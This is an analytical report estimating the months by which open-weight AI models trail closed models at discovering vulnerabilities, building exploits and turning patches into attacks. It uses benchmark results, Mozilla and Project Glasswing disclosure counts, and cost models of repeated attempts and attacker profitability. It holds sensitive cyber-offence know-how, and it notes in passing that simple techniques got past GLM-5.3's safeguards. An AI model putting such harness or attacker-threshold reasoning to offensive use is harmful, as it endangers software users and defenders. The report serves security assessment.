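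The ranking of the stages by lag is more certain than the lag in months at each stage. In Z.ai's table and in Lee and Brumley's tiers, the same open-weight models fall further behind in score when exploiting a flaw than when finding one, and AISI found a longer lag on cyber ranges than on short tasks. But the estimates for neighbouring stages span overlapping numbers of months, and each estimate is based on different models. A single evaluator could narrow the estimates by running one open-weight model and closed models released over a year through a discovery test, an exploit test and several cyber ranges, with the same budget for every model.

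## Allowing for repeated attempts and better tooling

Benchmarks usually give every model the same number of attempts at a task. Someone hunting for flaws in real software can keep trying until the money runs out, which favours cheap models. On AISI's short tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 45 times less than the closed model it matched. For some kinds of flaw, dozens of cheap attempts can work as well as one good attempt, and in those cases unadjusted benchmark results overstate the lag.

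### Why a crash makes cheap attempts useful

Many serious flaws in browsers and operating systems are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Developers can build a program with a checking tool, such as AddressSanitizer, that halts it as soon as this happens and reports where. Running the program on an input the model proposes then shows whether that input triggers a memory error, so nobody has to read the model's reasoning or decide whether to believe it. Wrong inputs are quick to rule out, so the model can try many of them.

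Anthropic used this arrangement with Mythos Preview. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the harness starts an isolated copy of the software, prompts the model to scan files, lets it test its guesses and treats a crash as confirmation. Anthropic reports that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

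### What $12.50 buys

If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability p, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

AISI puts the price per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus attempt buys 44 V4-Pro attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would succeed at least once in 44 attempts with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90%.

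The same calculation gives the success rate per attempt that an open-weight model needs to match one attempt by the closed model at the same total cost. An attempt cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6, so the price of one Opus 4.6 attempt pays for only two GLM-5.2 attempts.

| Closed model's success in one attempt | V4-Pro needs, with 44 attempts | GLM-5.2 needs, with 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|
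| 50% | 1.6% | 29% |
| 80% | 3.6% | 55% |
| 95% | 6.6% | 78% |

Repeated attempts therefore help V4-Pro enormously and GLM-5.2, the more skilled of the two, much less.

Models can also be compared by the average cost of a success, which is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate p. A success would cost $5.60 with V4-Pro at a 5% success rate and $25 with Opus 4.5 at 50%. V4-Pro is cheaper per success whenever its success rate is more than about 2% of Opus 4.5's, and GLM-5.2 is cheaper whenever its rate is more than about 40% of Opus 4.5's.

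These prices probably make the open-weight models look too cheap, because they come only from tasks that both models always solved. A task that a model solves one time in 20 is much harder, and failed attempts tend to run until they hit the token limit. If each V4-Pro attempt cost four times as much, $12.50 would buy 11 attempts, and the 90% chance of at least one success would fall to 43%. AISI also gave each model five attempts per task and quotes the price per task, so the dollar amounts may cover more than one attempt. The ratio between the two prices would be the same either way.

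### When more attempts don't help

If p is zero, no number of attempts will find the flaw, but a test can't easily show that p is zero. After n failures in a row, p could still be as high as about 3/n, because a model with that success rate would fail n times running about 5% of the time. After 44 failures p could still be 7%, and getting the limit down to 1% takes 300 failures. AISI's short tasks allow five attempts, and after five failures p could still be 45%. Kimi K3 built no full exploits for the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, which is compatible with a success rate of about 7% if the flaws are equally hard. A model with that rate would succeed 96% of the time given 44 attempts, so the result doesn't show whether Kimi K3 can never build such an exploit or just needs many attempts.

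The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, but models tend to repeat their mistakes. An average success rate of 5% per attempt might mean 10% on half of the flaws and zero on the other half. Forty-four attempts would then find nearly all of the first half, or about 50% of the total, instead of the 90% the formula gives.

Logic flaws are hard to detect automatically because the program does the wrong thing without crashing. For example, a website might show one customer another customer's invoices without reporting an error. The newsletter writer ndurner mentions a critical flaw in the digital currency Zcash, found by a researcher using Claude Opus 4.8, that would have let somebody counterfeit coins. Testers can sometimes write a check for a logic flaw, such as creating two accounts and trying to read one from the other, but a person has to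 work out the right check for each application.

Without a check on the results, repeated attempts also multiply false reports. Suppose a model wrongly flags a piece of safe code 5% of the time. Over 44 attempts, it has a 90% chance of flagging that code at least once, the same chance it has of finding a real flaw that it detects 5% of the time. If a reviewer on $60 an hour needs half an hour for each report, one false report costs $30, more than 100 attempts by V4-Pro. Fort blames such false reports for the end of the programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool.

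Closed models produce false reports too. ndurner describes a review in which the audit firm Least Authority used Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 and found six high-severity flaws, along with a "significant amount of duplicate issues and false positives". Open-weight models may be worse, at least judging by Kimi K3. The code-scanning company Semgrep found that the model's headline numbers looked strong but its precision, the share of its reports that were real, was weaker (*Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026)).

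### AISLE's test of small models

Days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE published a test that critics of Anthropic have cited since. AISLE's founder, Fort, extracted the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single question and no tools.

All eight models found the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fully worked out a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but called the OpenBSD code "robust".

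Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model rather than in the model. But Fort's models were given the flawed code, so they did not have to search for it. A large codebase can have hundreds of thousands of files, according to Fort. At $0.28 each, a single V4-Pro attempt on 100,000 files would cost $28,000, and 44 attempts on each would cost $1.2 million. Mythos Preview had to search for the flawed code, although it had tools, which Fort's models lacked. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the OpenBSD question hinted at the kind of arithmetic error involved, and that AISLE sells a product that competes with the approach Anthropic was promoting. Fort acknowledges that the models were pointed to the code and given hints, and calls the results an upper bound on what they would do in a fully autonomous scan.

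Semgrep tested how much it helps to point models at the right code. It ran several models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in the files that contained the two flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that none of them correctly identified either flaw, and that they mostly failed even when Semgrep narrowed the search to a single function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports better results on the narrower test. On the OpenBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 picked out the right function in eight of eight tests, and a Qwen model did as well as Opus 4.6. A DeepSeek model described the problem correctly but concluded that the code was safe. Narrowing the search helped both closed and open-weight models, which supports Fort's view that the surrounding system matters but doesn't show that a weak model can supply that system.

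AISLE answered the objection with a scanning pipeline that does the narrowing itself. AISLE's *System Over Model* tests the pipeline with six models on known flaws and their patched versions. The pipeline rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, but AISLE did not claim that it rediscovered the OpenBSD one. The independent blogger clearbluejar reran the pipeline with two open-weight models that each fit on one consumer graphics card, and describes it as a few rounds of questions over every file with no clever targeting. The pipeline therefore relies on repeated sampling instead of judgement about where to look.

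The approach must avoid false reports to scale, and the small models did badly at this. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six models the patched FreeBSD code, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, though they found the real flaw in the unpatched code every time. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions in every run.

A common way to reduce errors is to ask the model several times and count votes. Suppose it flags a real flaw in 50% of attempts and safe code in 10%. Requiring at least four flags out of ten catches 83% of the real flaws and flags only about 1% of safe code. But voting works only if the errors vary from one attempt to the next, and in Fort's test they mostly didn't. Three of the six models were wrong about the patched code all three times, so voting would not have corrected them.

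Fort's other test points the opposite way. He showed more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1, both open-weight, got it right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every version of GPT-4.1 got it wrong. The test is a single textbook exercise, which Fort believes the models almost certainly saw in training, so it is weak evidence about triage in general.

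### What a better harness adds

*Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, by security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo, compares open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs. In Claude Code, the open-weight models trailed Opus on the harder targets, but a better harness closed most of the gap. A lag measured in Claude Code may therefore partly reflect how well each model suits software that Anthropic designed around its own models. GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board. Because it has the same base model as GLM-5, Iozzo attributes its success to the training Z.ai added afterwards. However, matching Opus is a lower bar than matching Mythos Preview.

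Provos, in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, goes further and calls vulnerability discovery an orchestration problem rather than a frontier-model problem. He built a search workflow on IronCurtain, his open-source harness, and reports reproducing findings that Anthropic had credited to Mythos Preview. Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions* says he used commercial models such as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 is two months older than Mythos Preview, so on those flaws the harness made up for roughly two months of model progress. His results aren't evidence about open-weight models, and reproducing a published finding is easier because the researcher already knows there is something to find.

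A good harness seems to help less with building exploits than with finding bugs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, ran other frontier models in the same harness. Those models found "a fair number" of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned about them better than Cloudflare had expected, but only Mythos Preview went on to combine several small flaws into one serious attack.

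The private test of ten unpublished flaws, in which GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6, is the best evidence that an open-weight model can do better under some conditions. Its testers allowed up to 25 million tokens, ten times AISI's usual limit on short tasks. Ten flaws are too few to tell how much of the result came from the higher token limit.

### Bigger budgets for both sides

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, estimated that GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. It used tasks ranging from short terminal commands to reproducing real flaws, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take a person. Based on the GLM-5 result, the group suggested that hacking skill "may diffuse into open-weight form on relatively short timelines", as quoted in *Import AI 452* by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026).

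That comparison used a budget of two million tokens. With ten million, GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, but according to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so it kept its successes and got a second attempt at the rest. Even on the same budget, a model that solves a task half the time would solve it 75% of the time with a second attempt. Some of the rise must therefore come from the extra attempt rather than the extra tokens.

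Lyptus did not repeat the exercise for GLM-5, whose horizon at two million tokens was about 1.6 hours if it trailed by one doubling. The lag at ten million tokens depends on how much GLM-5 would have gained:

| GLM-5's horizon with ten million tokens | Increase | Lag behind GPT-5.3-Codex at 10.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 hours | 2 times | 9.8 months |
| 5.4 hours | 3.4 times, the same as GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.5 months |
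| 8 hours | 5 times | 2.2 months |

The direction of the correction is therefore unknown until somebody runs both models at the larger budget.

Closed models gain a lot from extra tokens. AISI ran seven of them, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on its cyber ranges and found that going from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular skill to get these gains. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", as many as Mythos Preview averaged in April. An attacker who needs to get in only once cares more about the best run than the average. In another set of AISI tests, with a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

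*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) shows how easily a study can miss an open-weight model's gains from a larger budget. It uses finished runs to calculate what each model would have scored under lower spending limits. On Cybench, higher spending raised success rates, but unevenly across models. V4-Pro's score hardly changed because its runs had a low limit from the start, so the result doesn't show that a larger budget wouldn't help it. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, larger budgets did not meaningfully improve scores.

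### Correcting a benchmark lag

An estimator should compare open-weight and closed models at equal spending, then check whether the open-weight model can solve the harder tasks at all. Suppose closed models cost $12 an attempt and an open-weight model, released in June, costs $3. Closed models from November, February and April find a given flaw in 30%, 50% and 75% of attempts. The June model averages 30%, which could mean that it finds every flaw in 30% of attempts, or that it finds half of them in 60% of attempts and never finds the rest.

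| Spending per flaw | June model, 30% on every flaw | June model, 60% on half the flaws | November closed model | February closed model | April closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 30% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| $12 each | 76% | 49% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| $60 each | 99.9% | 50% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |

The June open-weight model matches November's closed model per attempt, a lag of seven months. If the June model has a 30% chance of success on every flaw per attempt, comparing models at equal spending cuts the lag to two months, whatever the budget. If it can't succeed on half of the flaws, the lag is about four months at $12. At $60 it falls behind November's closed model, and the lag exceeds the seven months measured on the benchmark. A bigger budget can therefore lengthen the lag, because closed models also use the extra attempts to find flaws they missed.

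Evaluators rarely publish success rates for each flaw, so for now the correction is a judgement. For memory errors in software that a checking tool can run, it seems reasonable to take one or two months off the lower end of the 2.5-to-5-month discovery estimate, giving a range of about half a month to five months. The reduction reflects the price gap and Iozzo's result. The upper end stays the same to allow for flaws the open-weight model never finds. Logic flaws should keep the original range unless the tester can check them automatically.

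The estimated lag in exploit development needs little correction. ExploitBench already checks results automatically and gives each model several attempts, and in ExploitGym extra time added more exploits for the closed models than for Kimi K3. A large correction for intrusion would also be a mistake, because a failed attempt on AISI's ranges only uses up tokens, while on a company's real network it may set off an alarm and leave defenders watching for the next attempt.

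## Checking the result against bugs found in real software

CyberGym and ExploitBench use only flaws that were already known, which lets evaluators mark the answers but means that models may have seen those answers in training. Previously unknown flaws in real software are a useful check on the benchmarks because models can't have seen reports of them in training. Anthropic has published such finds since early 2026, and Z.ai since August. The dates of the finds fit the benchmark lag fairly well, but the numbers of flaws are much harder to use.

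### Closed models before April 2026

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried AI code audits years before they worked. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes early attempts in which models such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 read risky parts of the code and listed suspected flaws. The models showed some promise but raised too many false alarms for Mozilla to use them at scale.

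The 2025 CyberGym study also had models look for new flaws. *GLM-5.3*, a review of Z.ai's benchmarks, reports that the models produced 759 crashes, which people sorted by hand to confirm nine zero-days. Models that year could often crash software, but people still had to do most of the work of identifying which crashes mattered.

Claude Opus 4.6 changed this in February 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn the flaws it had found into working exploits, it succeeded only twice.

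### Firefox 150

In Firefox 150, released in April, Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. These are the best-documented bugs found by any closed model, because Mozilla owns the code, rated each bug itself and shipped all the fixes. It rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high-severity rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug.

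Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and Mozilla found the rest itself. It credits 271 of its own finds to Mythos Preview and says the other 111 came in roughly equal parts from Mythos Preview, other models and older methods. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423, or nearly three-quarters.

Anthropic points out that 271 is over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 found for Firefox 148, but the newer model accounts for only part of the increase. Between the two releases, Mozilla built its own harness, which makes a model write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discards those it can't reproduce. Mozilla attributes the increase to both better models and better harnesses, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

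The Firefox numbers are evidence of how well models find vulnerabilities, but they provide little evidence of how well models develop exploits. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits. It rates a bug as high severity if a checking tool reports a dangerous kind of memory error, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. Most such bugs are not enough to compromise Firefox on their own, because the browser isolates each website and an attacker has to combine several flaws to escape that isolation. Mozilla also saw the models try a known escape method many times and fail, because it had redesigned that part of the browser after human researchers used the method.

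According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mythos Preview's advantage on Firefox was apparently speed and volume. Many cheap attempts with an open-weight model can partly make up for that advantage, so the Firefox result is compatible with a fairly short lag in finding vulnerabilities.

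### Project Glasswing's funnel

By 22 May Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare alone reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Outsiders can check few of these, partly because security researchers normally keep a flaw private for up to 90 days so that the developer can fix it first.

Anthropic has published more about its own scans of over 1,000 open-source projects. By the same date, Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. Mythos Preview was therefore usually right that a flaw existed but much less reliable about how severe it was.

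The disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives the position on 2 November, now including finds by its other models:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates listed by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Most of the reported flaws (3,225) went straight to maintainers without the firms' review. Anthropic's definition of "real" also includes bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix, for example because nobody could reach the faulty code.

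By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported to them. The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few had patches and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had already explained in its own update that most of the 90-day windows were still open and that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down. The first explanation has weakened since, because by November many windows had closed and maintainers had still patched only 12% of the reports. The second has held up better, since Mozilla had the staff to fix all 271 of its bugs, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers.

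*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's claims with the company's own published ledger about five months into the project. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and two as duplicates. Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the reviewed flaws are real, and his figures give some reason for doubt. But maintainers had not yet settled about 2,100 other reports, and wrong reports may be quicker to close than right ones. Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 patches when the ledger listed 202, and he suspects sloppy record-keeping.

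### Z.ai's 2,436 flaws

Z.ai opened its own disclosure ledger on 14 August, the day it launched GLM-5.3. The company claimed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that these included flaws in operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and that some were about 40 years old.

Reports differ on how severe the flaws are. Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. SC Media gives the exact number, 1,097, but calls them medium to high. If SC Media's description is right, the number of high-severity flaws could be much smaller, so an estimator should treat 1,097 as an upper limit.

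Z.ai says it counted flaws only after expert review, in collaboration with security teams in China, according to baeke.info (2026). The largest contributors were a security company called Clouditera, which submitted 1,364 of the flaws, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University, which submitted 325, according to the benchmark review. Together they submitted 69% of the total. The same teams seem to have both searched for the flaws and judged them. By August Z.ai had disclosed details of only 53 flaws and the other 2,383 were under embargo, so outsiders could inspect about 2% of them.

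Anthropic's count had similar problems in its first weeks, and Anthropic also paid for its own reviewers. But unlike with Z.ai's count, outsiders such as Garrity have since been able to compare Anthropic's ratings with those of maintainers. Z.ai's ledger probably does show that GLM models can find real flaws in important software, since inventing flaws that maintainers will later check would be a foolish risk. It can't show how GLM-5.3 compares with Mythos Preview, and older models may have contributed to the finds, since Axios attributes them to Z.ai's "GLM models" in general.

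### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

The best evidence that GLM-5.3 can do work similar to Mythos Preview's comes from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues tested the model on benchmarks and then had researchers use it to look for unknown flaws, all in isolated environments.

Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. These success rates, 12% and 14%, are too close to separate the models. The uncertainty is larger than 410 attempts suggest, because the test has only 41 flaws and the ten attempts at each flaw are not independent. Fifty successes could mean five flaws exploited every time, or 25 flaws exploited twice each.

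Anthropic built the second benchmark, Binary Exploitation, itself. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, compared with 6 for Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6. The difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is too small to show which is better. This test alone is also weak evidence that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2. If the two were equally good and had four successes between them, all four would be GLM-5.3's about 6% of the time. But GLM-5.3 also doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score, which makes a real improvement much more likely.

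In one day-long session that needed less than an hour of human attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a working attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network devices. Anthropic reported the browser flaws to the maintainer and was still reviewing the others. A separate test of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash started from published flaws (n-days), so it did not test whether the model could discover new ones.

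The browser result goes beyond any benchmark, but one successful session doesn't give a success rate without a count of the sessions that produced nothing. The hour of human work also came from professional exploit researchers, who know which target to pick and when a model is making no progress. An hour from a novice would probably contribute less.

Anthropic had reasons to rate GLM-5.3 highly, because it competes with the model's developer and had restricted Mythos Preview. It also had a reason not to, since a high rating meant admitting that a free model nearly matches one it offers only to selected customers. The simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against safeguarded Claude models.

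CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is four months behind American models, counting those that only vetted users could reach, and Anthropic says its own findings broadly match. This supports the benchmark part of Anthropic's work, but CAISI's result doesn't cover the browser session, which the browser's maintainer is best placed to confirm.

### The lag in first dates

Real finds can be compared without counting them, by when open-weight and frontier models each first managed a particular feat, and the lag varies from feat to feat.

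| Feat | Closed model | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds several unknown, serious flaws in a major browser | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.3, weights public about 28 August | 6 to 7 |
| Developer claims over a thousand unknown flaws | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GLM models, 14 August | 4.2 |
| Finds unknown flaws and turns them into a complete exploit, largely on its own | Mythos Preview, 7 April | GLM-5.3, weights public about 28 August | 4.7 |

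The third row best matches what worries defenders, and it agrees with the 4 to 6 month lag in exploit development that benchmarks show.

The lag of six to seven months in the first row is longer than the benchmark estimate for discovery, which had an upper end of five months. It is probably too long and is best read as an upper limit, because a first date depends on when somebody tried, succeeded and published. Anthropic had researchers working with Mozilla on Firefox in February, and if nobody tested GLM-5.2 on a browser as carefully, we can't infer anything about its skill from its absence in the table. Irregular did give GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 a set of hard research problems and verified no solutions, which is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model able to do this.

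First dates can also understate the lag. Both developers used their models privately before announcing anything, and the true lag is longer if the closed model's first private success came earlier. Anthropic's dashboard includes flaws that Claude models discovered as far back as November 2025. Z.ai also needed time to collect 2,436 flaws, so the two delays partly cancel out.

### Why a count of flaws misleads

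Counts of flaws found in real software don't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview at finding them, because the two companies' counts measure different things. By 22 May outside firms had confirmed 1,094 high or critical flaws found by Mythos Preview. On 14 August Z.ai claimed 1,097 for its GLM models. On these numbers alone, the GLM models reached Mythos Preview's total in less than three months. They also found more flaws per project, with Z.ai reporting about 9.1 and Anthropic having reported about 7.5 by November.

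The two sides had different budgets and different help. Anthropic gave its partners usage credits, and they scanned private code that they owned and understood. Z.ai's partners scanned open-source projects, and the public total doesn't separate a model's work from that of Clouditera's staff. A bigger budget or more expert help raises the count without making the model any better.

Reviewers' rules matter almost as much. The security firm Trail of Bits runs its own AI-assisted search of 70 open-source codebases and lists 2,036 potential bugs reported. That total includes reports that maintainers closed on inspection, and maintainers have merged fixes for 466. Any of these figures could go in a headline:

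| Programme | Largest figure | Who checked | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview | 271 | Mozilla's own engineers | 271 |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, 2 November | 37,966 | Outside firms, for 6,376 of them | 629 |
| Trail of Bits | 2,036 | Project maintainers, in part | 466 |
| Z.ai's ledger, August | 2,436 | Z.ai's partner teams | No comparable figure |

Garrity's comparison found that severity is easy to inflate. If Z.ai's ratings were as inflated as Claude's, about 615 of the 1,097 flaws would remain high or critical after maintainers reviewed them. This is only an illustration, since nobody has compared Z.ai's ratings with maintainers' at any scale. Counting every memory error as serious isn't necessarily dishonest. Mozilla does this because it would rather fix a harmless bug than leave a dangerous one.

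Duplicates also inflate the count, and they become more common as more people search the same code with similar models. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, gives the example of a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. Two finders may both honestly count a flaw they discovered independently, even though the software has only one flaw fewer.

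Developers also choose what to announce. They publish a flaw the model found in the Linux kernel and leave out the projects in which it found nothing. Embargoes temporarily add to this bias, because outsiders can see only the flaws that have already been fixed, and those may be the easier ones.

Open-weight models come later, so they search software from which bugs found by earlier models have already been removed. Any model that scans Firefox now, for example, is searching code that no longer contains about 300 bugs that Mythos Preview found. This lowers open-weight models' bug counts regardless of their skill, which exaggerates the lag.

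A low count of vulnerabilities can be hard to interpret, as it was for the data-transfer tool curl. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five reports from Mythos Preview. Garrity recounts that three were false, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. SecurityWeek reports that experts disagreed about whether the model had failed or curl was in good condition after years of scrutiny. Nobody can settle that without knowing how many flaws are left in curl.

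### A fairer comparison

Evaluators could avoid most of these problems by giving every model the same job:

- Freeze one version of the code in perhaps 30 projects, and include code written after all the models finished training.
- Give each model the same harness, the same amount of money and the same limit on human help, and record the minutes.
- Mix the models' reports together and have one group of reviewers judge them without knowing which model wrote which.
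- Use the maintainers' severity ratings, and publish the false reports along with the real ones.
- Include closed models from at least a year of releases, so that the result converts into months.

Running the models on the same code also lets evaluators estimate how many flaws they all missed. Suppose a closed model from April finds 60 confirmed flaws, an open-weight model finds 40, and 30 flaws are on both lists. The open-weight model found half of the flaws the closed model found. If it also found half of all the flaws in the code, the total is 40 ÷ 0.5, or 80, and the closed model found 75% of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The estimate of 80 is probably too low, because both models tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

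Comparing which flaws each model found also makes the difference clearer. The closed model found 30 flaws that the open-weight model missed, and missed 10 that the open-weight model found. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 500 tries. To estimate the lag, the evaluator would then test older closed models on the same code. If one from February found 30 flaws, the open-weight model would fall between the February and April closed models.

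Much of the material for such a test already exists. Anthropic has reported about 4,500 flaws for which it knows of no patch, and Z.ai had 2,383 under embargo in August. Few of these can have been in any model's training data. A government institute could hold both lists, run GLM-5.3 on the projects in Anthropic's list and Mythos Preview on those in Z.ai's, and count how many of the listed flaws each model rediscovers. It would need to run both tests because a list made by one model favours that model. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before it reveals the details, so the institute could confirm that nobody had changed Anthropic's list to suit the result.

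Reviewers' time would be the main expense. If they spent a full day on each report at $60 an hour, reviewing 200 reports from each of four models would cost about $384,000. A smaller sample would be enough for a first attempt, provided the institute picked the reports at random.

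## Deciding how much capability an attacker needs

Once attackers have a model that can break into their chosen target, a better model elsewhere makes no difference to that attack. The important date for the target's defenders is when an open-weight model first crosses a threshold, the lowest level of skill at which the attack works often enough to repay its cost.

The date when open-weight models become capable enough for an attacker can move by months depending on the threshold chosen. Going by published ExploitBench scores, GLM-5.2 passed 20% in June 2026, GLM-5.3 passed 50% in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 70% in the autumn. No open-weight model had passed 90% by the end of November.

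The capability an attacker needs also rises over time, because defenders use frontier models too. Firefox is a harder target since Mozilla fixed the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found, and someone looking for a zero-day in it now needs a model that can find bugs Mythos Preview missed. This argument for watching the frontier is much weaker for n-days, because every flaw that defenders fix gives attackers another one to try on machines that haven't been updated.

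### Setting a threshold

Suppose an exploit costs C to build and the attacker can use it on N targets. Each target costs c to attack, and with probability p the attack succeeds and brings in V. The attack pays if

N × (pV − c) > C

If each target costs $1 to attack and one in ten yields $500, a target brings in $49 on average. An exploit that costs $1,000 becomes profitable at the 21st target, and one that costs $17,000 at the 347th. Attackers seeking profit therefore have more reason to exploit flaws in software that thousands of organisations expose to the internet. A spy agency may have only one target but value it enough to pay for a far more expensive exploit.

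An estimator can set the threshold for a particular organisation in four steps:

1. Name the attacker. An expert can rescue a model that gets stuck, so an expert's threshold is lower than a novice's.
2. Name the target, and check how quickly its owner installs updates. Slow updates lower the threshold.
3. Write down the task, the budget and the deadline, such as "build an exploit from a published fix, for under $5,000, within a week".
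4. Find the first closed model and the first open-weight model known to have done it.

### Turning patches into exploits

Attackers used to need weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

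Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave six Claude models 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models saw the changed code and could run the engine from before and after each fix, but had no internet access. They first had to trigger each flaw, with three attempts and three million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview triggered 14 flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. Opus 4.8 triggered 11, and the older Opus 4.5 triggered two.

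Mythos Preview turned eight of its crashes into exploits that ran its own code. It finished the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 managed two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the other models none. Mozilla had published the fixes a median of 19 days before shipping them, so a fast attacker would typically have had more than two weeks to target Firefox users before they could install a fix.

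The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models had to compare compiled programs. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws, for about $2,200 in total. It used eight of them to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine, for $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control, although Opus 4.8 came close. Microsoft had rated 14 of the flaws less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those.

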